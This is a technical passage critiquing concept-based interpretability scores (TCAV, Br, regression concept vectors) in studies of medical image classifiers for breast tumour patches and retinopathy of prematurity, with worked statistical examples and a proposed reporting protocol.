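The 2018 study tested these scores on a network that classifies small patches of tissue by whether they contain tumour. The patches came from Camelyon16 and Camelyon17, two public collections of lymph node slides from breast cancer patients. Graziani and colleagues used more than 40,000 patches at the highest magnification to retrain ResNet101, a standard 101-layer network first trained on everyday photographs. The retrained network correctly classified 92.4% of patches from unseen patients. A leading classifier for the same task reached 98.7%, and the researchers compare their training set with one of 600,000 patches.

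They fitted the concept vectors on the 300 patches with hand-outlined nuclei and computed sensitivities on 300 other patches from Camelyon17. Contrast had a TCAV score of 0.75 and a Br of 0.25. For the texture measure called correlation, the TCAV score was 0.1 and Br was −1. The 2020 paper gives scores for all four measures with a usable fit:

| Measure of the nuclei | TCAV | Br |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 0.34 | 0.10 |
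| Contrast | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Angular second moment | 0.05 | −0.53 |
| Correlation | 0.01 | −1 |

The texture results are consistent with how pathologists read nuclei, treating dark, irregular texture as a warning sign. Higher contrast tends to raise the predicted probability of tumour, while higher angular second moment (more uniform nuclei) and higher correlation (smoother nuclei) tend to lower it. However, all three measures are computed from the same table of neighbouring grey levels, and a uniform nucleus scores high on angular second moment and low on contrast. Their vectors may largely overlap, so the three results are weaker evidence than three independent ones would be.

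A simpler calculation supports the result for contrast. Before fitting any vectors, the researchers correlated each measure with the network's output on the patches with outlined nuclei. Contrast had the highest coefficient, 0.41, so it accounts for about 17% of the variation in the output. This calculation uses no gradients or fitted vectors, but it can't separate contrast from other features that vary with it.

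The result for area is harder to interpret. Pathologists give higher grades to larger nuclei, so one would expect a clearly positive influence. However, the TCAV score of 0.34 means that only about a third of the patches had a positive sensitivity, while the positive Br means that the average was above zero. This can happen if the positive sensitivities are larger in magnitude than the negative ones. For instance, with 34 patches at +0.10 and 66 at −0.03, the mean is +0.014. A few patches on which the network was undecided could have produced the positive average, because the sensitivity of a probability tends to be largest there.

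The bell-curve formula gives a rough idea of how lopsided the sensitivities were. TCAV scores of 0.72 and 0.01 correspond to ratios of 0.58 and −2.33, so at equal R² the scaled Br for contrast would be 0.25, close to the reported 0.27. For area, the same calculation gives −0.18, but the reported value is +0.10. The paper doesn't state which layer the scores come from. A histogram of the sensitivities to area would have been more informative than either score.

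### Comparing layers with UBS

All of these scores are hard to compare between layers of different sizes. In a space with d dimensions, the dot product of a gradient with a randomly chosen unit vector is typically about 1/√d times the gradient's length. This factor is 1/896 for the 802,816 flattened activations of the breast network's first layer and 1/45 for the 2,048 pooled activations of res5a. If the gradients had equal lengths, a random direction would have a sensitivity about 20 times larger at res5a than at the first layer.

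UBS is an alternative score from radiomics, a field that describes medical scans with many computed measures of shape and texture. *Explainable deep learning models in medical image analysis* (2020), a survey, expands the name as "Uniform unit Ball surface Sampling" and reports that the score allowed explanations across several layers of a network for mammograms. The name refers to drawing random directions from the surface of a ball of radius one, which gives a standard of comparison for a given layer.

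A similar correction is to divide each sensitivity by the gradient's length and multiply it by √d. A random direction then typically has a value of about 1 or −1 at any layer, so a value of 5 means the direction aligns with the gradient much more strongly than expected by chance.

Even after correcting for dimension, steps along the concept vectors at different layers aren't equivalent. Nicolson and colleagues argue that concept vectors can't be consistent across layers, meaning that a step along the vector at one layer doesn't generally produce the corresponding step at a later one. Curvature can therefore have different scores at two layers without either score being wrong, and a higher score at one layer doesn't show that the network uses curvature there.

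### What to report

For each class and feature, a histogram of the sensitivities shows how many images have positive or negative values, how large those values are, and whether a few images dominate. If there are too many features for histograms, the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles give much of the same information. The share of positive sensitivities, which is the TCAV score, can be reported with them.

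The mean sensitivity, expressed as the output change per standard deviation of the feature, measures the size of the effect, which Br does not. It needs a confidence interval, but the usual formula gives one that is too narrow. For example, if the mean over 400 images is 0.10 and the standard deviation is 0.20, the standard error is 0.20/√400 = 0.01 and the 95% interval runs from 0.08 to 0.12. But all 400 sensitivities use the same concept vector. As Schnoor and colleagues point out, an error in that vector affects all the images together, so the spread between images does not measure the vector's uncertainty.

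To include the uncertainty from fitting the vector, the analyst repeatedly draws a new sample of patients, refits the vector and recomputes the mean. If refitting alone gives the mean a standard deviation of 0.05, the combined standard error is √(0.01² + 0.05²) = 0.051, and the interval runs from 0.00 to 0.20.

The results table should list R², measured on unseen images, in a separate column from the response. If the response is strong but R² is only 0.2, a better measure or a larger concept set is needed. A weak response with an R² of 0.8 suggests that the layer encodes the feature but the output hardly depends on it. Multiplying the response by R² would hide the difference between these cases.

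## Comparing sensitivity across classes

The retinopathy network has three output nodes, one for each grade's logit, and the test images fall into the same three grades. An analyst can compare different nodes on the same images, or the same node on images of different grades. These comparisons measure different things, and an analyst can easily change both the node and the images at once without noticing.

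### Comparing nodes and comparing images

The numbers in this table are invented. They give the mean sensitivity to curvature for each logit and each group of eyes.

| | Normal eyes | Pre-plus eyes | Plus eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal logit | −1.0 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Pre-plus logit | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Plus logit | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

Each column compares the output nodes. In normal eyes, a step towards higher curvature favours plus over normal because it lowers the normal logit and raises the plus logit. Differences between eyes can't explain this result because all three numbers in the column come from the same images.

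Comparing images along a row shows that the plus logit responds almost four times as strongly to curvature in normal eyes as in plus eyes. This may be because the response levels off once the vessels are very curved. But plus eyes also have wider vessels, and their photographs may differ in quality, so curvature may not be the reason.

The plus logit responds more strongly to curvature than the normal logit in both groups, with magnitudes of 1.5 against 1.0 in normal eyes and 0.4 against 0.3 in plus eyes. Comparing the normal logit in normal eyes (−1.0) with the plus logit in plus eyes (0.4) could wrongly suggest the opposite. This mistake is easy to make with TCAV scores because the usual score for a class combines that class's logit with that class's images.

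Near the output, a logit's sensitivity can be the same for every image. When it is, any difference along a row must come from something else, such as softmax or using a different concept vector for each grade.

### The matrix of relevance scores

In their 2020 paper, Graziani and colleagues extended the bidirectional relevance score, Br, to several classes by computing it for every combination of node and image class. For node m and images of class k, the score is

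Br(m, k) = R² × μ(m, k) / σ(m, k)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that node's sensitivities over those images. The scores form a square matrix with a row for each node and a column for each image class, like the table above. The paper interprets the diagonal entries as the concept's relevance to correct classification, and the off-diagonal entries as the effect of increasing the concept on misclassification.

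The researchers tried this on a network that recognises handwritten digits. The concept was eccentricity, which is higher for elongated digits, and the regression had an R² of 0.86. They concluded that a vertically stretched three is more likely to be mistaken for a nine, a seven or a five. They suggest that developers could use such a finding to make the network depend less on eccentricity when it classifies threes.

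There is little evidence for this, because the researchers computed the matrix's 100 entries from 30 test images. If the digits were equally common, each mean and standard deviation came from three images. Stretching a few hundred images of threes and counting the errors would test this directly.

Comparing Br scores computed separately for each class can also give the wrong answer, because each score is divided by its own standard deviation. Suppose that, on images of threes, the sensitivity of the "three" logit has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0, while that of the "nine" logit has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. With an R² of 0.86, Br is 0.86 for "three" and 4.3 for "nine", so eccentricity looks five times as relevant to "nine". But increasing eccentricity raises the "three" logit twice as fast on average, which usually makes the model less likely to mistake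 a three for a nine. The useful quantity is the sensitivity of the "nine" logit minus that of the "three" logit on each image, which can't be calculated from the two Br scores.

The paper describes the off-diagonal entries as the concept's relevance to the softmax output, but its formula uses the logits. With several classes, the sensitivities of a class's logit and its softmax output to the concept can have opposite signs.

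### How softmax links the classes

Write hₖ for the logit of class k, pₖ for its probability and Sₖ for its logit sensitivity along the concept vector. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

log pₖ = hₖ − log Σⱼ exp(hⱼ)

A small step along the concept vector changes hₖ at the rate Sₖ. It changes the second term at the rate Σⱼ pⱼSⱼ, because each logit contributes in proportion to its share of the sum, and that share is its probability. This rate is the probability-weighted average of the logit sensitivities, S̄. The rate of change of log pₖ is therefore Sₖ − S̄, and multiplying by pₖ gives the rate of change of the probability itself:

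probability sensitivity of class k = pₖ(Sₖ − S̄)

Summing this over the classes gives S̄ − S̄ = 0. The probabilities always sum to one, so any probability that one class gains must come from the others.

Suppose the logit sensitivities to curvature are −1 for normal, 0.2 for pre-plus and 1.5 for plus, both in an eye that the network considers almost certainly normal and in one that it considers probably plus:

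| | Logit sensitivity | Probability, near-normal eye | Probability sensitivity | Probability, severe eye | Probability sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | −1 | 0.90 | −0.120 | 0.01 | −0.022 |
| Pre-plus | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.096 | 0.19 | −0.195 |
| Plus | 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.024 | 0.80 | 0.218 |

In the near-normal eye, S̄ is −0.9 + 0.018 + 0.015 = −0.867. The pre-plus sensitivity of 0.2 is above this average, so the probability of pre-plus rises with curvature. In the severe eye, S̄ is −0.01 + 0.038 + 1.2 = 1.228, which is well above 0.2, so the probability of pre-plus falls.

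The sign for pre-plus changes even though all three logit sensitivities stay the same. The reversal makes clinical sense because more curvature shifts a near-normal eye from normal towards pre-plus, and a severe eye from pre-plus towards plus. Neither this reversal nor the normal grade's smaller response in the severe eye (−0.022, compared with −0.120) shows that the network treats curvature differently in the two eyes. The normal grade's response is smaller because the severe eye's probability of normal is already close to zero.

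Opposite signs also arise partly because the class probabilities must sum to one. Unless all the logit sensitivities are equal, the class with the highest one gains probability and the class with the lowest one loses it. If curvature raised the logit for normal at a rate of 0.5 and the other two at 1.0 and 1.5, the probability of normal would still fall. With two classes, the probability sensitivities are always equal and opposite, so the second adds no information. With three, normal and plus could both lose probability to pre-plus, so finding opposite signs for them is informative, but less so than two independent results would be.

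Statisticians face the same problem when they interpret models with several outcomes. In *Interpreting Multinomial Logit Coefficients*, Rodríguez analyzes data on 1,717 young men who were in school, at home or working. With school as the baseline, the coefficient for being Black was 0.311 for working and 0.813 for being at home. The positive coefficient for working means that, among men with the same education and experience, Black men had a higher probability of working relative to being in school. But their probability of working was about four percentage points lower on average, because the coefficient for being at home was larger. For individual men, the effect on the probability of working ranged from −12.5 to +5.9 percentage points, although the model used the same coefficients for all of them.

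When the categories have a natural order, as the grades of retinopathy do, the probability of the middle category can also rise with a small increase in a feature but fall with a larger one. Greene (2013), in *Models for Ordered Choices*, fitted a model to 4,483 Germans' ratings of their own health, grouped into five categories. For an average person, one more year of education raised the probability of the middle category by 0.0024, but 8.6 more years lowered it because more of the probability had moved to the two highest categories.

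### Why one logit is not enough

Using logits avoids the influence of the current probabilities, but the sensitivity of a single logit is still ambiguous. Wang and Wang (2022) point out in *Why Not Other Classes?* that adding the same amount to a feature's weight for every class changes each class's explanation but leaves the predictions unchanged.

For example, a second network could have logit sensitivities of 1, 2.2 and 3.5 for normal, pre-plus and plus, where the first has −1, 0.2 and 1.5. The normal logit falls with curvature in the first network and rises in the second, yet both can give identical probabilities for every image. The differences between the sensitivities are the same in both networks: 1.2 between pre-plus and normal, 1.3 between plus and pre-plus, and 2.5 between plus and normal.

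Training also pushes the logits in opposite directions. Suppose the network gives a plus eye probabilities of 0.2 for normal, 0.3 for pre-plus and 0.5 for plus. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, then pushes the three logits in the proportions −0.2, −0.3 and +0.5, which add up to zero. Under plain gradient descent, each activation's last-layer weights for the three classes therefore keep the same total they had at random initialization. If the weight for plus increases, the combined weight for normal and pre-plus decreases by the same amount. Opposite signs for two logits are therefore not two separate findings.

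The alternative is a contrast, which subtracts the sensitivities of other classes. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, compare three versions. The mean contrast subtracts the average of all the other classes, the max contrast subtracts only the other class with the highest logit, and the weighted contrast subtracts an average weighted by the other classes' probabilities. For the plus logit in the example above, they give:

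| Contrast for plus | Near-normal eye | Severe eye |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| Max | 2.50 | 1.30 |
| Weighted | 2.39 | 1.36 |

Multiplying the weighted contrast by p(1 − p) gives the probability sensitivity exactly. For the severe eye, this gives 1.36 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.218, as before. The formula is the same for a network with one output, except that it uses the logit sensitivity instead of the weighted contrast.

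Wang and Wang illustrate the difference with a photograph of a black-footed albatross that a network had mistaken for a northern fulmar, a similar seabird. A heatmap of the albatross logit marked some regions as counting against "albatross". Blurring those regions should have raised the probability of albatross from 0.22, but it lowered the probability to below 0.05. When they instead blurred the regions marked by a heatmap from the weighted contrast, the probability rose to 0.84.

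Eriksson and colleagues repeated the paper's experiments with their own code. On nine networks for everyday photographs, small pixel changes that followed the gradient of one logit mainly raised that logit, whereas changes that followed the weighted or max contrast raised the probability and the accuracy. In a bird classifier, they blurred everything except the regions that favoured the second most likely species. That species' share of the top two probabilities rose from 0.29 to 0.46 with ordinary heatmaps and to 0.76 with contrastive ones.

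These experiments tested heatmaps, not concept vectors, but both methods start from the gradient of a class output, so the choice of output should matter for concept vectors too. The mean contrast behaved much like the single logit, as expected with hundreds of classes, because each of the other classes gets a tiny weight. With three grades, each of the other two gets a weight of one half, so the mean contrast could differ more from the single logit.

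A difference between two named logits is easier to interpret than the max or weighted contrast when comparing groups of eyes. The difference "plus minus pre-plus" is 1.3 in both example eyes. The weighted contrast falls from 2.39 to 1.36 only because the main alternative to plus changes from normal to pre-plus.

### A narrow range lowers R²

Classes can also appear to differ because a feature varies more in one than in the other. If e is the typical size of the prediction error (the root mean square) and the predictions are right on average, then

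R² = 1 − (e / standard deviation of the feature)²

In a group where tortuosity has a standard deviation of 0.04, a prediction error of 0.02 gives an R² of 1 − (0.02/0.04)² = 0.75. In a group with a standard deviation of 0.02, the same error gives an R² of zero, meaning the predictions are no better than guessing the group's average for every eye.

Statisticians call this range restriction. *Correlation in restricted ranges of data* (Bland and Altman, 2011) gives the example of a study of 150 adults with diabetes, in which waist size and body mass index (BMI) had a correlation of 0.85. The study also reported different correlations across BMI categories. Dividing patients by BMI limits how much BMI can vary within each category, which changes the correlation even if the underlying relationship is the same for everyone.

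The effect can make a good measurement look poor. *Development and validation of an integrated wearable system for continuous cardiorespiratory monitoring* compared a prototype sensor with a reference device in healthy young adults. Their blood oxygen levels hardly varied, with a standard deviation of 0.88 percentage points after activity. The correlation between the devices was low, and changing one of the 20 readings by a few points shifted it noticeably. The paper attributes this to the lack of variation rather than to the sensor.

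Normal eyes vary little in tortuosity, so a low R² among them, such as the zero that Graziani and colleagues reported in 2019, doesn't show that the network encodes tortuosity less accurately in normal eyes than in plus eyes. Br is proportional to R², so the range of tortuosity also affects how relevant tortuosity appears. If the mean sensitivity is three times its standard deviation in both groups, Br is 2.25 in a group with an R² of 0.75 and zero in a group with an R² of zero.

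Reporting each grade's prediction error in the feature's own units helps show whether a gap in R² comes from a difference in range or in accuracy. If the error is 0.02 in both grades, the gap comes from the range. A larger error in one grade would suggest that the regression works less well there, or that the software measures the feature less accurately.

Combining the grades widens the range of tortuosity, but it can also produce a high R² when the regression only separates the grades. Suppose tortuosity has a standard deviation of 0.02 within normal eyes and within plus eyes, and the two averages are 0.069 apart. With equal numbers of each, the combined standard deviation is 0.04. A regression that predicted the grade's average for every eye would have an error of 0.02 and a combined R² of 0.75, even though its predictions would not vary within a grade. The analyst should therefore report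 R² for the combined set and within each grade. If it is high overall and zero within grades, the vector may encode disease in general rather than tortuosity.

### Separate vectors, separate scales and small classes

If the analyst fits a separate concept vector for each grade, a difference in sensitivity may come from the vectors rather than the network's response. Suppose the gradient of the plus logit is (0.5, −0.25) in every eye. A curvature vector of (0.8, 0.6), fitted on normal eyes, gives a sensitivity of 0.25. A vector of (0.6, 0.8), fitted on plus eyes, gives 0.10. The response appears to fall by more than half, although the vectors are only 16 degrees apart. A third vector, (0.28, 0.96), would reverse the sign, giving −0.10.

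Separate fits are still useful for checking whether a vector has picked up other signs of disease. For a comparison, the analyst can apply both vectors to both groups of eyes. If the plus logit responds more strongly in normal eyes along both vectors, the difference doesn't depend on the choice of vector. The analyst should leave out a vector from any grade where the fit has an R² near zero, since it may be little more than a random direction.

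Scaling can create or remove differences as well. If the analyst divides Br scores by the largest absolute value separately for each class, the classes are no longer comparable:

| | Normal, original | Normal, scaled | Plus, original | Plus, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature | −0.4 | −1 | 4.0 | 1 |
| Width | −0.2 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 |

After scaling, curvature seems to matter equally for both classes in these invented scores, and width seems to matter less for plus than for normal. Yet the original scores for plus are ten times as large as those for normal for curvature, and five times as large for width. Dividing every score in the table by 4.0 would preserve these ratios.

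The third problem is that some classes have few images. Graziani and colleagues' test set had 817 normal eyes, 148 pre-plus eyes and 20 plus eyes. If the sensitivities in each group had a standard deviation of 0.20, the standard error of the mean would be 0.20/√817 = 0.007 for normal eyes and 0.20/√20 = 0.045 for plus eyes. A TCAV score based on 20 images is even less precise. If 16 of the 20 sensitivities are positive, the score is 0.8, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.56 to 0.94.

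These figures are calculated as if every image were independent, but the images may not be. Switzerland Omics' *Stats Correlation, regression and repeated data* (2021) summarises Bland and Altman's earlier warning that treating repeated observations from several people as a simple sample can be highly misleading. If the 20 images in the plus class came from ten infants, with two nearly identical images each, the standard error would be about 0.20/√10 = 0.063.

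Normal eyes make up 83% of the test set, so an average over all images mostly reflects them. If the mean sensitivities were 0.1 in normal eyes, 0.2 in pre-plus eyes and 0.9 in plus eyes, the average over all images would be 0.13, while the average of the three group means would be 0.4. Reporting the mean for each grade separately avoids choosing between these two averages.

### A protocol for comparing classes

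1. Fit one concept vector on eyes of all three grades, using terms for grade and vessel width to remove their influence as far as the data allow. Report R² and the prediction error for the whole set and for each grade.
2. For every test image, compute the sensitivity of all three logits along this vector.
3. On each image, subtract one logit sensitivity from another for a named pair of classes. Pre-plus minus normal and plus minus pre-plus correspond to the two boundaries that graders have to draw.
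4. Convert the differences to logits per standard deviation of the feature, using the same standard deviation for every grade. Otherwise, a grade with a wider range of values would appear to respond more strongly.
5. Average the differences separately for normal, pre-plus and plus eyes, and give the number of images and infants in each group.
6. Compute intervals by resampling infants.

The difference between two classes' logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If the plus logit minus the pre-plus logit has a sensitivity of 0.13 per standard deviation of curvature, an increase of one standard deviation multiplies the ratio of the plus probability to the pre-plus probability by about e^0.13 = 1.14. A ratio of 0.50 would become 0.57, so pre-plus would still be more likely than plus.

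To compute the intervals, the analyst refits the vector on resampled infants, as before, and also resamples the infants in the test set, keeping each infant's images together. Each draw gives a new average for each grade and new gaps between grades. The interval for each quantity is the middle 95% of its values across 1,000 draws. If there are very few plus eyes, some draws may contain only two or three affected infants, which makes the interval only a rough guide.

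The interval for the gap between two grades shows whether their responses differ. Suppose the average response to curvature is 0.10 in normal eyes, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.18, and 0.06 in plus eyes, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.16. The gap is 0.04, and if the two estimates were independent, its interval would run from about −0.09 to 0.17. That interval includes zero, so these results would not establish that the network responds differently in the two grades, even though only the interval for normal eyes excludes zero. Because both averages use the same concept vector, their errors are usually related, so the analyst should take the interval from the resampled gaps.

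## The retinopathy of prematurity study, read closely

Graziani and colleagues concluded in 2019 that vessel curvature separates normal eyes from eyes with plus disease in their network, and that tortuosity matters only for plus disease. The direction of the curvature result is believable, but the tortuosity claim rests on a regression that failed in normal eyes. The researchers later obtained a much better fit for tortuosity but didn't publish a new relevance score.

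### The images and the network

The study used 4,800 photographs of the retina taken with a RetCam, a commercial camera. Software that Brown, Campbell and colleagues published in 2018 turned each photograph into a vessel map, which the researchers shrank to 224 by 224 pixels. The training set had 1,084 normal, 1,074 pre-plus and 1,080 plus images, which add up to 3,238, but the paper gives the total as 3,024. The 2020 paper repeats the mismatch without explaining it.

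The 1,080 plus images could be rotated and flipped copies of as few as 135 originals. The data that Brown and colleagues studied support a number near 135. Contemporary Pediatrics reports that 3.1% of their 5,511 photographs showed plus disease. At that rate, 4,800 photographs would include about 149 with plus disease, or 129 without the 20 in the test set.

The researchers retrained the Inception-v1 classifier to output a probability for each grade, using 100 passes through the vessel maps. They tested it on 985 images, only 20 of which had plus disease.

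### How well the network graded

The network graded 90% of the training images and 81.5% of the test images correctly. Its test accuracy was slightly lower than the 82.9% that a program would get by always answering "normal", because 817 of the 985 test images were normal.

Accuracy is a poor measure here, though, because always answering "normal" would miss every diseased eye. The network was trained on equal numbers of each grade, so it probably answered "pre-plus" too often for a test set that is mostly normal. Most of its errors were normal eyes that it graded too high, usually by one step.

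The AUC, which doesn't depend on how common each grade is, was 0.97 for normal and 0.93 for plus. The network ranked eyes well, so it is reasonable to ask what it had learned. But the plus figure depends on only 20 images. Even if all 20 came from different infants, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval from about 0.85 to 1. The paper doesn't state whether the researchers kept each infant's images on one side of the split. If they didn't, all of the test results are probably too favourable.

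### The fits and the relevance scores

The researchers fitted regression concept vectors for each of the six vessel measures at several layers. They did this separately for images of normal eyes and images of plus eyes, but not for pre-plus.

Mean point diameter and median curvature had the best fits in both grades. In normal eyes, the regression predicted diameter better than curvature, but in plus eyes it predicted curvature better from the middle layers onwards. Across three repetitions, the intervals for R² were narrow and the vectors were almost identical. The study concluded that the network learns these features better in its deeper layers.

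The cumulative tortuosity index (CTI) was the exception. In normal eyes, the regressions for its mean and median fit so poorly that the researchers clipped R² to zero, which is only necessary when R² is negative.

The researchers then computed bidirectional relevance scores (Br) on the test images at Mixed5c, near the network's output:

| Measure | Br, normal | Br, plus |
|---|---|---|
| Median curvature | −1 | 1 |
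| Mean point diameter | −0.99 | 0.56 |
| Median CTI | almost 0 | 0.56 |

Graziani and colleagues interpret the negative scores to mean that more curved or wider vessels shift the prediction away from normal, towards pre-plus or plus. They describe curvature as particularly good at distinguishing normal from plus. In their reading, tortuosity has little relevance in normal eyes but matters as much as dilation in plus eyes. They suggest that only the plus output may respond to tortuosity, but say this needs more experiments.

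### Which of these scores can be compared

The signs are the easiest part to interpret. In normal eyes, the score for normal falls along the curvature vector, and in plus eyes, the score for plus rises along it, which agrees with clinical practice. The two signs are not fully independent, because softmax and training both tend to push the two scores in opposite directions, but a network that had learned the reverse relationship would have produced the opposite signs.

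Curvature's score has an absolute value of exactly 1 in both grades, so unless the two original scores happened to be equal, the researchers must have scaled each grade separately. The −1 and 1 then mean only that curvature had the largest score in magnitude within each grade, not that it matters equally in both.

The same problem affects dilation, which seems to matter less for plus (0.56) than for normal (−0.99). The original scores could show the opposite, but the paper doesn't give them.

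The researchers fitted each grade separately, which adds to the difficulty. If they also used each grade's own vector to compute its sensitivities, part of any gap between grades may come from differences between the vectors.

Even within a grade, the ranking may reflect how well the regressions fit more than how the network uses each feature. As noted earlier, when only averaging and a linear layer follow the chosen layer, Br scores computed from the probability in a single-output network rank the concepts by R² alone. Mixed5c is such a layer in the standard Inception-v1 design. Nearly the same thing happens with three grades when only two of them have non-negligible probability, as in the study's example of a correctly graded normal eye, where the probabilities are 0.99 for normal, 0.009 for pre-plus and practically zero for plus.

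This argument applies only if the researchers differentiated the probability. They probably did, because they refer to the "network output" and interpret the scores as changes in probability. The published scores for normal eyes also roughly fit the pattern. The two best-fitted measures, diameter and curvature, have almost equal scores, although curvature has the slightly larger score despite its worse fit. The measure with the failed fit has a score near zero. If the researchers used logits instead, the standard deviation should have been zero and Br undefined.

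Another weakness of the scores for plus is that they come from only 20 images. If the sensitivities follow a bell curve and the true ratio of their mean to their standard deviation is 2, a sample of 20 will typically give a ratio between about 1.2 and 2.8. The identical scores of 0.56 for diameter and tortuosity are therefore weak evidence that the two features matter equally.

### Does tortuosity matter only for plus?

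The near-zero Br score in normal eyes is best treated as a missing measurement. R² is a factor in Br, so when R² is zero, Br is zero however strongly the network responds. (The paper describes the score as almost zero, so R² at Mixed5c may have been slightly above zero in some repetitions.) Looking at the sensitivities alone wouldn't have helped, because a vector from a failed regression may be little better than a random direction.

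The fit may have failed simply because normal eyes differ little in tortuosity, and a narrow range lowers R². The study's random forests ranked median CTI more consistently than any other measure as useful for separating normal eyes from the rest, which gives some reason to expect the network to respond to tortuosity when it recognises normal eyes. The network might still ignore CTI if curvature already gave it the same information, but the CTI score can't show whether it does, because the failed fit forced that score to zero.

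In their 2020 paper, Graziani and colleagues fitted the vectors again on normal and plus eyes together. They also replaced the flattened activations with pooled ones. With average pooling, R² was:

| Measure | conv1 | Mixed3b | Mixed4b | Mixed4c | Mixed5c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median CTI | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Mean CTI | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Median curvature | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
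| Mean curvature | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Segment diameter | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Mean point diameter | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

With maximum pooling, the values for median CTI were a little lower, ranging from 0.59 to 0.67. At Mixed5c, where the 2019 study computed its relevance scores, the regression now predicted median tortuosity about as well as median curvature (0.72 and 0.71). The new fits also weaken the earlier conclusion about depth, since five of the six measures have their highest R² at Mixed3b, a fairly early layer.

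These results remove the main reason to think the network doesn't encode tortuosity, but they don't show that it encodes differences in tortuosity among normal eyes. In a regression on a mixed set, separating the grades raises R². If the set had equal numbers of each grade and the same spread of tortuosity within both, grade alone would give an R² of 0.72 when the two averages were 3.2 within-grade standard deviations apart. That gap is wide, so the regression probably also captured some variation within the grades, but that variation could be mostly among the plus eyes. The prediction error in normal eyes alone would settle this, but the paper doesn't report it.

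The researchers also did not publish new relevance scores for retinopathy. The 2020 paper reports Br only for handwritten digits and breast tissue. Graziani's doctoral thesis, *Interpretability of Deep Learning for Medical Image Classification* (2021), refers readers to the 2020 paper for the retinopathy work. The claim that tortuosity matters only for plus therefore remains untested.

The 2019 study paired the normal output with normal eyes and the plus output with plus eyes, so its comparison can't show whether only the plus output responds to tortuosity, as suggested. To test that, an analyst would have to compute all three outputs on the same eyes, along one vector. The matrix of scores in the 2020 paper has a place for each of these combinations, but the researchers filled it in only for digits. Their code for the 2019 study is public, but the retinal images are private, so an outside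 group would have to repeat the work on another collection of images.

Even a well-measured score of zero for CTI would apply only to that formula for tortuosity. The study's score of −1 for curvature suggests that the network responds to bending in normal eyes.

### The plus eye that the network graded as pre-plus

The study also includes results for single images, one of which shows an eye with plus disease that the network graded as pre-plus. The network gave probabilities of 0.22 for normal, 0.70 for pre-plus and 0.08 for plus. All six measures were higher in this eye than in the correctly graded normal eye. For example, the two curvature measures were 0.118 and 0.447, compared with 0.040 and 0.095 in the normal eye.

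Graziani and colleagues computed the classifier's sensitivity to each measure for this one image. They report that higher curvature or tortuosity would have raised the probability of plus. They also plotted the activations in two dimensions with UMAP, a technique designed to keep similar images close together, and found this eye on the border between pre-plus and plus.

The individual scores can show whether the network responds in a sensible direction, but they don't explain the error. If the plus output rises with curvature in most eyes, it also does so in nearly every eye the network doesn't grade as plus. An explanation would have to show how this eye differs from the plus eyes the network graded correctly. Its vessels may have been less curved, but the paper compares it only with a normal eye.

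The scores also don't show how much more curvature would have made plus as likely as pre-plus. The difference between their logits would have to change by log(0.70 / 0.08) = 2.17, but the study shows individual relevance on a scale from −1 to 1, which can't be converted into logits per unit of curvature. With a sensitivity in those units, a reader could check whether the extra curvature needed was small or more than any real eye has.

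The eye may also have been a borderline case for which the network's classification was defensible, since experts often disagree about the line between pre-plus and plus. The network also assigned normal almost three times the probability it assigned plus disease, which is odder given how far the eye's measurements were from those of the normal example. Something outside the six measures, such as vessels missing from the map, may have counted against plus.

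### What a vessel map removes and what it keeps

Because its input was a vessel map, the network couldn't use the colour of the retina directly, and it couldn't respond to a haemorrhage unless the segmentation mislabelled one as a vessel. This rules out many of the shortcuts people worry about in medical classifiers and makes the study's emphasis on vessel measures more reasonable. The design is still in use. *Automated diagnosis of plus form and early stages of ROP* (2026) grades plus disease from extracted vessels alone, because the grade depends on tortuosity and dilation, and adds the original photograph only to determine the stage.

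Besides curvature, tortuosity and width, a vessel map shows how many vessels there are, where they branch, how far they extend and where the segmentation made mistakes. None of the six measures describes these other properties directly, so the network could depend on one of these properties without any effect on the published scores.

Coyner, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Not Color Blind*, found that such maps carry information about race. They used 4,095 photographs of 245 infants whose parents had reported their race as Black or White. Three experts had judged all the infants' retinal vessels normal. The researchers turned the photographs into maps with a segmentation network and trained classifiers to predict race from the maps, keeping all images of each infant in the same part of the data split. Several of the researchers had also worked on the 2019 retinopathy study.

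They measured success with the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for perfect predictions and was about 0.39 here for guessing. On single images, colour photographs reached 0.999 and the unprocessed greyscale maps 0.938. The researchers then removed information step by step. They kept only pixels above a minimum vessel probability, made all of those pixels equally bright, and finally thinned every vessel to a line one pixel wide:

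| Minimum vessel probability | Equal brightness | Equal brightness, one pixel wide |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.960 | 0.882 |
| 39% | 0.810 | 0.762 |
| 59% | 0.781 | 0.756 |
| 78% | 0.679 | 0.705 |
| 98% | 0.394 | 0.397 |

The middle rows are probably closest to the maps in the 2019 study, if its software used a cut-off near one half. Predictions from those maps were far from perfect but much better than guessing. Vessel width can't be the whole explanation, because predictions from the thinned maps were almost as good.

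*Association of Biomarker-Based Artificial Intelligence with Risk of Racial Bias* (Coyner, Singh and colleagues, 2023), the peer-reviewed version, reports the same results, with a 95% interval of 0.926 to 0.950 for the greyscale maps. A second team member had also repeated part of the work with a different split and training schedule, and got 0.97. These checks make a simple error such as leakage between infants less likely, though they all use data from the same group of hospitals.

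The researchers consider two explanations. The vessels themselves may differ between the groups, or the segmentation network may trace them differently in darker and lighter eyes. They favour the second explanation, because 93% of the infants in the network's training data were White and the network marked more vessel pixels in White infants' eyes. But they had trained the network on greyscale images with adjusted contrast, so they don't think differences in tracing fully account for the result.

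None of this shows that the retinopathy network uses race, because Coyner and colleagues trained their classifiers specifically to predict race, and information can be present in an image without affecting a different network's output. They also report that retinopathy models built on these maps have performed well in various populations. In 2023 they recommended measuring performance separately in each relevant group, whatever the input.

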